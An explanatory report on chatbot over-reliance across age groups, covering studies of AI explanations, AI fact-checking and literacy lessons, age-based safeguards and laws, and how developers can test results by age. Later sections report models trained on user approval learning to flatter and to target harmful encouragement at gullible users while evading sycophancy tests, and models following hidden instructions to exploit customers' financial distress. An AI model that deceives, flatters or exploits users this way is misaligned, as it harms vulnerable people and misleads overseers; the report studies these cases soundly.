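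For routine reminders, participants most often approved of explanations based on earlier conversations, which they found warm. In emergencies they preferred sensor readings and a direct tone. One man said he would be angry if the assistant were too sweet while his kitchen might be on fire. Confidence percentages were the least popular in both situations. A woman asked what a figure of 92% was based on. A bare percentage gives people nothing to check, whereas a smoke detector's reading at least shows them where to look.

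One participant attributed this dislike of numbers to her generation. She may be right, but the study had no younger group, so it can't show whether younger people dislike them too.

The larger study, *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), tested some of these preferences experimentally. It showed 140 people with an average age of 66 storyboards about an assistant called Robin, which explained each reminder or alert by referring to either an earlier conversation or current sensor data. Each participant saw a randomly assigned version of Robin that was warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved.

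In emergencies, participants rated explanations based on sensor data higher for trust, intelligence and several other qualities. For routine reminders, the source of the evidence made no clear difference. Sensor data also raised trust in the reserved version of Robin by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, but left trust in the outgoing version almost unchanged.

Participants trusted the warm Robin more than the blunt one and said they would rely on it more, although both gave the same facts. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the warm Robin would report more trust about two times in three. There was no sign that warmth mattered less in emergencies, which seems to contradict the interviews. But several participants found the blunt Robin rude or condescending, and the experiment had no neutral version, so people may still want an assistant to be direct in an emergency,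 as long as it isn't rude.

Mathur, Rahman and Desai recommend building warmth into explanations for older people. This is reasonable advice for making an assistant pleasant, but risky as a way to improve checking. Warmth raised trust without adding any evidence, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers. Sensor data is more likely to help with checking because people can sometimes confirm it themselves. If Robin explains that the bin is full, Arthur, the older man in the storyboards, can check by lifting the lid.

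Still, a sensor can be wrong too. One man in the interviews pointed out that his watch often misread his heart rate when he was sweating, and wondered whether the assistant would detect the error. Researchers could include false alarms and test which explanations help people catch them. They should also include younger adults, who were missing from both studies.

### Asking an AI to check the news

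People can also have an AI do the checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences over a month at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 67 British and American adults aged 20 to 63 to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. AI had generated the fake items.

The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot tried to persuade people who were wrong and supported those who were right.

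Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the conversations, and people who had been wrong changed their minds 81% of the time. But participants' accuracy on new items immediately afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where the trend amounts to a fall of about 26 points over the month. Participants had become worse at telling real items from fake ones, not just more inclined to call everything real, because their accuracy on real items did not improve.

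This doesn't establish that using AI damaged a lasting skill. Each session also began with a test without AI, and accuracy on that test fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. If participants had lost their ability to spot fakes, the loss should have shown up clearly here too. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper 15-point fall came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness after talking to the chatbot. Both scores behind that figure come from tests that followed a conversation with the AI, although Conner-Simons, in MIT's own summary, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it as a comparison with performance before the study.

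The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants without a chatbot might have become bored by the third session and done just as badly, or the last set of fakes might have been more convincing. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but weaker reason to think they made people worse at it. The team's earlier experiment, with 80 people in a single session, fits the doubt about learning. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with AI and returned to 60% on new items without it.

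Participants often misjudged what they had learned. In the month-long study, 18 of the 67 doubted at first that the AI was teaching them anything but believed by the end that it was. They had some reason to trust its verdicts, since the researchers had removed the six news items that it got wrong. Because those items were removed, the study can't show what happens when people depend on an AI fact-checker that makes mistakes.

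The MIT team thinks an AI would teach better by asking questions than by giving answers. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better at spotting fakes afterwards (correlation 0.29). But guiding questions were even more strongly associated with accuracy in the tests before the conversations (0.46). The questions may have taught people something that lasted from one session to the next. Alternatively, people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had different conversations because the chatbot didn't need to argue with them. Only an experiment that assigns the two styles at random could separate these explanations.

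The study reports results for all ages together, and no participant was over 63, so it doesn't show whether a retired person would gain more from the chatbot or lose more when it was gone.

### Lessons about AI

Of these aids, only lessons have been directly compared across ages. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who used ChatGPT and had no university degree. One group watched a short animation about which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT, a second saw the same messages as images, and a third had no lesson. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various questions.

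| | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask safer questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Riskier questions included whether to see a doctor about symptoms and what a blood test result meant, while safer ones included what a blood test measures. On average, the lessons discouraged people from asking ChatGPT the riskier questions but not the safer ones, even though their overall trust in it fell. The other trials could not show this kind of selective effect.

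For the riskier questions, Ayre and colleagues found no significant difference between adults under 45 and those aged 45 and over in their intentions or in how much the lessons changed those intentions. This is encouraging, but the older group combined people in their forties with pensioners, and only 113 participants were 65 or over, so the comparison could easily have missed a lesson that worked for people aged 50 but not for those aged 75.

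Age did matter for the safer questions among people who had no lesson. Those under 45 were less willing to ask them than those aged 45 and over (3.65 versus 4.10). Ayre and colleagues report an age gap only for people who had no lesson. The lessons may have made younger adults more willing to ask safe questions and older adults less willing, and an average across ages would hide these opposite effects.

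The trial measured intentions immediately after the lesson, and the lesson taught people which questions to avoid asking chatbots, not how to check the answers. The trial took place in late 2024. As chatbots improve, people who avoid them for a whole category of questions may miss a growing number of useful answers, so teachers will need to keep revising such advice.

Other evidence on teaching older people is thin. AAP's *Fact from fiction boomers to spot AI traps in one hour* describes a one-hour media-literacy course for 79 Australians aged 55 and over. Afterwards, participants were 27% better at sorting reliable from untrustworthy content and 32% more confident that they could verify information. AAP mentions no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from taking a similar test twice. The added confidence would be harmful if it lasted longer than the improvement in skill.

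*We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) describes Litti, a chatbot that teaches people over 65 about AI. Their AI-literacy scores rose, but the increase was not statistically significant and there was no control group. Liu and Li (2026), in *How Teacher–Learner–AI collaboration empowers AI literacy of older adults*, observed classes at a Chinese school for older people and interviewed 12 learners and three teachers. Such interviews can help a teacher plan a course but can't show how well it works. None of the three projects included younger learners for comparison.

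Higher AI-literacy scores don't guarantee better judgement either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how LLMs learn scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.2 versus 51.4). But they rated their own ability to recognise persuasion by AI only slightly higher than the control group did (5.5 versus 5.4), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

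Lessons can also make people too suspicious. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Decreases Believability*, found that people already had a slight tendency to judge online news false. They warn that careless teaching about AI could make people doubt genuine news. Practice with errors, which made young children check more claims, carries the same risk for adults. A teacher can test a class on both true and false answers to see whether it has become more discerning or merely more suspicious.

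## Should safeguards depend on a user's age?

Age is a sensible basis for protecting minors but a poor way to identify adults who over-rely on chatbots. The law already gives parents authority over their children, and an age cutoff is easy to define. Adults have a right to make their own choices, and experiments so far haven't found a gap in over-reliance between younger and older adults that would justify treating them differently.

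A company can give everyone the same protections, such as a reminder to check medical answers. It can reserve protections for one age group, as OpenAI does with teenagers. Or it can ignore age and respond to the subject of a question, signs of distress, or a user's request for help checking answers.

### Whom would a warning for older users reach?

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 younger users and 1,000 older ones, and 30% of the younger users and 40% of the older ones over-rely on it. A warning that only older users see would reach 400 of the 700 people who need it and miss the other 300. It would also go to 600 older people who don't need it.

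| Who sees the warning | Over-reliant users reached | Over-reliant users missed | Users warned needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Older users only | 400 | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 users picked at random | 350 | 350 | 650 |
| Users whose behaviour triggers it | 490 | 210 | 260 |

The last row assumes a trigger that catches 70% of the people who over-rely and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

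Using age to decide who gets safeguards is only a little better than choosing at random. As a test for over-reliance, being in the older group has a d′ of about 0.3, where zero is chance. A behavioural trigger would do better than age if it caught more than 57% of over-reliant users and wrongly flagged fewer than 46% of the others. This is harder than it sounds, because a company sees only what people do in the chatbot. If a user reads an answer and then phones a pharmacist, the company will probably record that the user never checked it.

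Whether to warn a group also depends on how much harm a needless warning does by annoying people and teaching them to ignore warnings. Each useful warning comes with 1.5 needless ones in the older group and about 2.3 in the younger group. Warning only the older group therefore makes sense only if the benefit of a useful warning is between 1.5 and about 2.3 times the harm of a needless one. For a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the benefit is surely greater than that, so both groups should see the warning. For a film recommendation, it is probably smaller, so neither group should see one.

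A much larger age gap would change the answer. If 5% of 1,000 younger users and 60% of 1,000 older users over-relied, warning only the older group would reach 600 of the 650 people who needed it. The studies of chatbot advice give no reason to expect a gap that large. Even the age gap in the Kobe trolley experiment was much smaller, and that experiment didn't measure mistakes.

These figures also count people a warning reaches, not people it helps, and warnings alone seem to change behaviour rather little.

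### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It adds settings and features to ordinary ChatGPT and is not a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes extra safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, along with reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

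Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's. They can then block access at certain times ("Quiet Hours") and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

The features most relevant to over-reliance concern homework. Study Mode offers questions and hints instead of a finished answer, and ChatGPT may suggest it when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. Parents or teenagers can also set "Study Hours", during which Study Mode is on by default. These features could reduce over-dependence, but none of the features OpenAI describes prompts a teenager to check an answer against another source, so they do less to keep teenagers from accepting false answers.

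Some of the protections don't work well. The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and, in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But after the launch, it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have.

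The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, none of which received an alert. Parents were alerted only about accounts with weeks of such conversations. Real teenagers may have longer chat histories, so the alerts may work somewhat better for them. Still, most parents would expect an alert the first time their child mentions suicide.

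Teenagers could easily get around Study Mode by choosing "Show me the answer", or by deleting a prefix from the message box during the Study Hours their parents had set. A 15-year-old would probably find both ways within a week.

### Estimating a user's age

A rule for teenagers works only if the company knows which users are teenagers. Some give their real age when they sign up. For the rest, OpenAI uses a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the company is unsure of a user's age.

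An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as a teenager can correct the error by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. That limits the loss of privacy, but the adult still has to show their face or ID to a company they may never have heard of to get back the version they had been using.

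OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are imperfect, but neither page gives an error rate. Even a good system can misplace many adults, because adults usually outnumber teenagers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults into the teen version, so a third of the people there would be adults. The other 10 teenagers would get the adult version.

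In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT never moved accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even after many days, and even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The adult testers may not have used ChatGPT as teenagers do, which would weaken the other signals of age, but telling ChatGPT that they were 13 was a clear signal.

Estimating old age would be harder. ChatGPT's age setting has only two categories, under 18 and 18 or over, so it treats people of 25 and 85 alike. The topics a user asks about would be a poor guide, since a 50-year-old who looks after her father may ask about pensions, arthritis and dementia. People who worry about scams also have good reason not to send an unfamiliar company a photograph of their passport as proof of age.

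### Minors

Age limits are crude for minors too. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same ChatGPT for Teens, though they may differ more in judgement than a 17-year-old and a 20-year-old do. But there are good reasons to accept a crude limit here. Parents are responsible for their children and can adjust some of the settings. A regulator can also easily check whether a company protected an account it knew belonged to a 15-year-old, but would find it much harder to check whether the company had correctly judged each user's maturity.

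The drawbacks of over-protecting a teenager are also temporary. A sensible 16-year-old who finds Study Hours patronising will age out of them in two years.

In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad. His objection had some merit, because people can get many general-purpose chatbots to produce harmful text if they try hard enough, so a strict reading could have kept teenagers away from useful ones as well.

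### Older adults

The arguments that support age limits for minors mostly fail for older adults. No law makes a competent person's children responsible for her when she turns 65, and she would never outgrow the restrictions. She is free to take bad advice from a chatbot, just as she is from a neighbour.

An age rule would also be wrong for many people. A 70-year-old retired pharmacist probably knows more about warfarin than most 30-year-olds. If ChatGPT gave her simplified answers and extra warnings because of her age, she could reasonably feel insulted, and she might switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

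Politicians sometimes assume more about older people than the evidence supports. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, that cognitive changes "appear to make older adults more susceptible to confusion and deception". They cited a news item from 2012, and the more recent scam-email experiment by Alberts and colleagues doesn't support their claim.

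The senators' questions were better than the premise behind them. The senators asked whether the companies record harms by age group, how they allow for users with cognitive impairment, and whether they can alert an older person's family or carers to a worrying conversation.

Family alerts are harder to justify for adults than for teenagers. An alert could reveal a woman's illness or finances to a son she hasn't told, and if someone is taking her money, it is sometimes a relative. It would be better to let adults of any age name a trusted contact in advance and choose what that person is told. Someone with early dementia could set this up while she still understood the choice.

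People who most need a safeguard may not turn it on if it is optional. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a chatbot persona, might never have turned on such a setting. He would have been safer if the chatbot had been unable to tell any user that it was a real woman.

### A bill for seniors that mostly ignores age

After OpenAI's August launch, Fast Company Middle East's *The case for ChatGPT for seniors* raised the idea of an equivalent for older people but did not recommend one. The most detailed proposal for protecting older people is the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a bill that two US senators introduced in July. It defines an older adult as someone aged 65 or over but applies most of its rules to users of every age.

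Under the bill, every chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals. It could not pass itself off as human or as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent designs that encourage excessive reliance, exploit memory problems or pressure people to stay when they try to leave.

Other duties depend on what the user asks. A chatbot would have to recognise when someone wants personal guidance on a "high-stakes decision", such as starting a medicine, writing a will or moving retirement savings. It would then have to advise the user not to rely on it alone and to check with a trusted person or a professional.

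A safeguard that doesn't depend on age would cover both a grandmother and her grandson if they asked whether they could take ibuprofen with warfarin. It might also have helped Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who, according to the senators' letter, repeatedly delayed recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools. An age-based trigger would also have covered Riley, but not a 40-year-old man in the same position.

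The bill's main remedy for high-stakes questions is another warning, which people who ask about their health every day may soon stop reading. Its rules for emergencies could also prevent useful help. They would bar a chatbot from advising on managing medication in a medical emergency, which, read literally, could stop it from explaining how to use an adrenaline pen while an ambulance is on its way.

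Age matters most in the bill's reporting rules. Companies would report serious incidents separately for users under 50 and for four older age groups, but they would not have to collect or estimate anyone's age. This would protect privacy but leave gaps in the figures, since companies could only report the ages they already know.

*Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, presents the bill as supporting users' autonomy. Most of the text fits that description because it leaves people free to ignore the advice. But the bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The same is true of the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Kelly introduced in June to promote research on how AI affects older people.

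### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system can break the rule through its effect alone, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone.

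The ban on exploiting people's age protects both children and older people without requiring a separate product for either. Much over-reliance falls outside it, though. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer about ibuprofen, it probably isn't exploiting anyone's age, even if the answer harms an older person more. A chatbot that noticed a user's confusion and used it to sell her worthless insurance would be a much clearer case of exploitation.

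Article 9 covers high-risk systems, which include AI that grades students or helps decide who gets a job. Providers of these systems must consider whether they are likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. This means they must always consider minors, but must consider older people only where they count as a vulnerable group. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because a teenager or a pensioner uses it.

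The duty to consider these groups is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as grading and hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The ban in Article 5 still applies.

### What California requires

California has the most specific age rules, and they are changing. Its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal content, whatever the user's age. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, prevent it from producing sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks. TechInformed reports that children must be reminded every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

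The extra duties depend on what a company knows, so a company could avoid them by not finding out a user's age. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, makes that harder by requiring apps to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer who receives this information counts as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. If a parent has set up a phone correctly, companies could therefore stop guessing a user's age from topics and bedtimes.

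Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

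From 1 July 2027, according to the official summary on CalMatters' (2026) legislative website, companies must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must submit to independent child-safety audits. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or their parents, can sue.

SB 1119 also deletes the older law's rules for known minors. Those rules still apply in December 2026, because ordinary California laws take effect the following January. But the summary gives no date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect in January with the rest of the law, children could have fewer specific protections for the six months before the new duties begin.

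Neither California law has equivalent rules for older people. A US Senate bill to make chatbots verify users' ages, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, cleared the Judiciary Committee in May 2026 with its original text entirely replaced. Verification would affect adults of every age, because companies would have to check that they are over 18.

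## How should developers test and oversee systems whose users differ?

A developer needs separate results for each age group, even if it applies the same rules to all of them, because a chatbot's average can improve while one group fares worse. Suppose nine in ten users are younger and ask 20 questions a week, while the rest are older and ask five. If both groups get wrong answers at the same rate, older users receive less than 3% of the wrong answers. An update then lowers the share of wrong answers that younger users accept from 30% to 29%, but raises the share that older users accept from 40% to 60%. The overall share falls from 30.3% to 29.8%, so the update appears to be a slight improvement.

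### Rates, exposure and severity

Separate rates still don't show which group suffers more errors. These are the weekly figures per person before the update:

| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers received | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 30% | 40% |
| Errors accepted | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Older users are worse at rejecting errors, but younger users accept three times as many because they ask four times as many questions. How much harm this does also depends on how serious the errors are:

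$$\text{harm} = \text{questions} \times \text{share wrong} \times \text{share accepted} \times \text{average harm per accepted error}$$

If an accepted error costs a younger user £10 on average and an older user £40, the younger user loses £3 a week and the older user £4, so the older group is worse off after all. Severity is the hardest of the four numbers to obtain, but a developer can estimate it roughly by topic, because a wrong answer about a drug dose usually matters more than one about a film.

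Grouping people by age can also hide a problem. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked Americans to return goods or change orders through an AI customer-service agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly for white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

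| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| African American Vernacular English | 41% | 40% | 33% |

Combining the two dialects gives about 45% or 46% at every age, so results reported by age alone would have shown no problem. But among people aged 55 and over, the gap between dialects was 19 points. Its exact size is uncertain because the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers included only 22 people, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .001).

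### How many testers does a comparison need?

Small groups make age differences hard to detect. If each person sees one wrong answer, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers that the two groups accept. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the groups accept 30% and 40% of wrong answers, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 people per group.

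| True rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 30% and 40% | 353 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,372 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people, so small age comparisons miss most modest differences, and they overstate the ones they find. An experiment with 56 younger and 74 older people, as many as Tamura and colleagues tested with the trolley problem, would detect a difference between 30% and 40% only about 22% of the time. The observed gap would have to be about 16 points to be statistically significant, so whenever the experiment detected the true 10-point gap, it would exaggerate it.

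Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people a test needs, but not proportionally, because a person who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2, showing each person five wrong answers would reduce the number from 353 per group to about 127. Showing each person twenty would reduce it only to about 85 and would bore many of them.

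Testing whether a safeguard works better for one age group takes far more people than testing whether it works at all. Suppose a warning lowers older users' acceptance of errors from 40% to 30% and leaves younger users' acceptance at 30%. If each person saw one wrong answer, a developer would need about 680 people in each of four groups (younger and older, with and without the warning) to reliably detect that difference in the warning's effect.

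### Can an LLM stand in for an older user?

Developers often test AI systems on simulated users, LLMs that play the part of a customer. Simulated users cost far less than hundreds of real testers, but they are not very realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated customers who volunteer their full name, email address and order number, when a real customer might just ask for help with a return. The extra information makes the task easier, so the test can overstate how well the system works.

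In Seshadri and colleagues' study, success rates with simulated users differed from those with real Americans by about 15 percentage points on average across difficulty levels. The simulations made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Average success also ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which LLM played the customer. But the simulated users had no assigned age, so the study doesn't show whether an LLM told to act like a 70-year-old would do so convincingly.

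There is some evidence that LLMs don't simulate users of different ages accurately. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), simulated older shoppers barely differed from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned their health or unfamiliarity with technology. A simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. This is probably because people aged about 18 to 45 wrote most of the text used to train LLMs. But the researchers compared the simulated shoppers with their own expectations of each age, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with real people, since many real 70-year-olds also shop without mentioning their health.

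Developers can use simulated users to find obvious failures cheaply before testing with real people, but not to determine what share of older users would accept a wrong answer.

### What happens when users' approval shapes a chatbot?

Developers can train a chatbot partly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, but users can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a hard question with a confident guess, which is right 60% of the time, or admit that it isn't sure. Users rate the guess +1, or −1 if they notice that it is wrong, and rate the admission 0.4 on average. Guesses then average 0.28 from users who catch nine in ten errors, which is less than the admission gets, but 0.76 from users who catch only three in ten. If conversations contain clues about which kind of user is asking, training on these ratings can teach the model to admit uncertainty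 to the first group and guess confidently with the second, even if nobody intended it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of behaviour in small LLMs trained on simulated approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models learned to give it to those users and behave normally with everyone else. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not detect the change in that case. Those models are now far out of date. The experiment showed that such targeting was possible but did not show that it happened to real people, and it concerned gullible or dependent users rather than older ones.

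In April 2025, user approval misled OpenAI. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests had looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for delaying a launch.

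In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar incentives in user ratings of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers. They used an LLM to flag conversations that could distort users' beliefs or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. But it was above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

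Raw user approval therefore rewards some of the wrong things, but developers don't have to use it in that form. Anthropic trains a separate model to score answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they are. When Sharma and colleagues used these scores to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of problematic answers didn't change much. Anthropic's scoring seems to avoid most of the incentive toward problematic answers found in users' ratings, but without discouraging such answers. The study didn't compare age groups.

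A business can also turn a chatbot against vulnerable users without retraining it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLMs hidden instructions to promote an option the models would normally advise against. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could choose a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way, though GPT-6.1-sol hardly promoted the option it was assigned.

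Developers could use the experiment's method to test whether a model's answers vary with a user's age. Jiang and colleagues sent each model pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the nine open-source models, saying money was tight increased exploitation by about 10 percentage points more than saying it was not an issue. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did, so sounding inexperienced doesn't always increase exploitation. A developer could send the same question from a user who mentions being 24 and one who mentions being 74, and compare the answers.

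### What do conversation records reveal about checking?

Conversation records show what people type, but much of the important checking happens outside the conversation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' next messages. In about three quarters of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An LLM classified those replies as asking for evidence or confirmation, disputing the answer, or carrying on without doing either.

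Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases and carried on in the rest. The remaining 71% can't be read as the rate of over-reliance, because the records don't show whether the answers were right, and someone who opened a reliable website before replying would still count as accepting. Yazan and colleagues could see such checks only because their participants had installed a browser extension.

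The study also left out answers that users didn't reply to. If a woman on warfarin reads that ibuprofen is safe, closes the chatbot and takes the tablet, she doesn't appear in the figures.

Visible questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, so the average of 28.7% describes most conversations poorly. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. The correlation between replies in the same conversation was about 0.2, which is why the sample-size example above used that figure.

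The chatbots' answers were often hard to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small audit, the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, so the true share may be nearer 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with an address. Developers can make answers easier to check without knowing anything about their users.

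Records are better for finding rare problems, provided there are enough records. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076%. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 53% chance of seeing at least one such case, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 cases a day.

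### Which results do developers already publish by age?

No major developer appears to publish how often users of different ages accept wrong answers. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 gives results by type of forbidden content. The tests measure what the model writes in deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI notes that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Usage figures would supply the first number in the harm calculation, the number of questions. Outside testers have compared ChatGPT before and after a change, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that some protections got worse when the teen version launched. But adult testers can't show how often teenagers believe wrong answers.

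Older people have received less attention from safety researchers. *GrandGuard* (2026) sorts the risks of chatbots for older users into 50 types and tests models against them, because earlier research on this group had mostly examined whether AI was useful rather than whether it was safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that chatbots' advice was consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users across several models and subjects. An answer that suits most people can be dangerous for someone with little money or poor health, so a test should specify who is asking.

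Tests with real people can be large enough to compare groups. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India took part in experiments on policy, investments or food supplements. About two thirds of them talked to an AI instructed to steer their views. The main analyses don't compare ages, but every measure of changed beliefs or behaviour differed between countries, which is a good reason not to assume that one age group's results apply to another.

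That study also shows why developers can't just count manipulative phrases. The AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy when instructed to, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on that topic.

### A testing and oversight scheme

Before a major release, a developer could recruit about 130 people in each of four age bands, such as 18–34, 35–54, 55–69 and 70 and over. Each person would see five wrong answers mixed with a larger number of right ones. Under the assumptions above, a test of this size would usually detect a 10-point gap between two bands. Four bands allow six comparisons, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm, so the developer should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

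Developers should recruit some older testers through libraries, clinics and community groups, because those who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. They should let these testers use their own phones and include people who have never used a chatbot. Children need a separate study, with parental consent and harmless questions.

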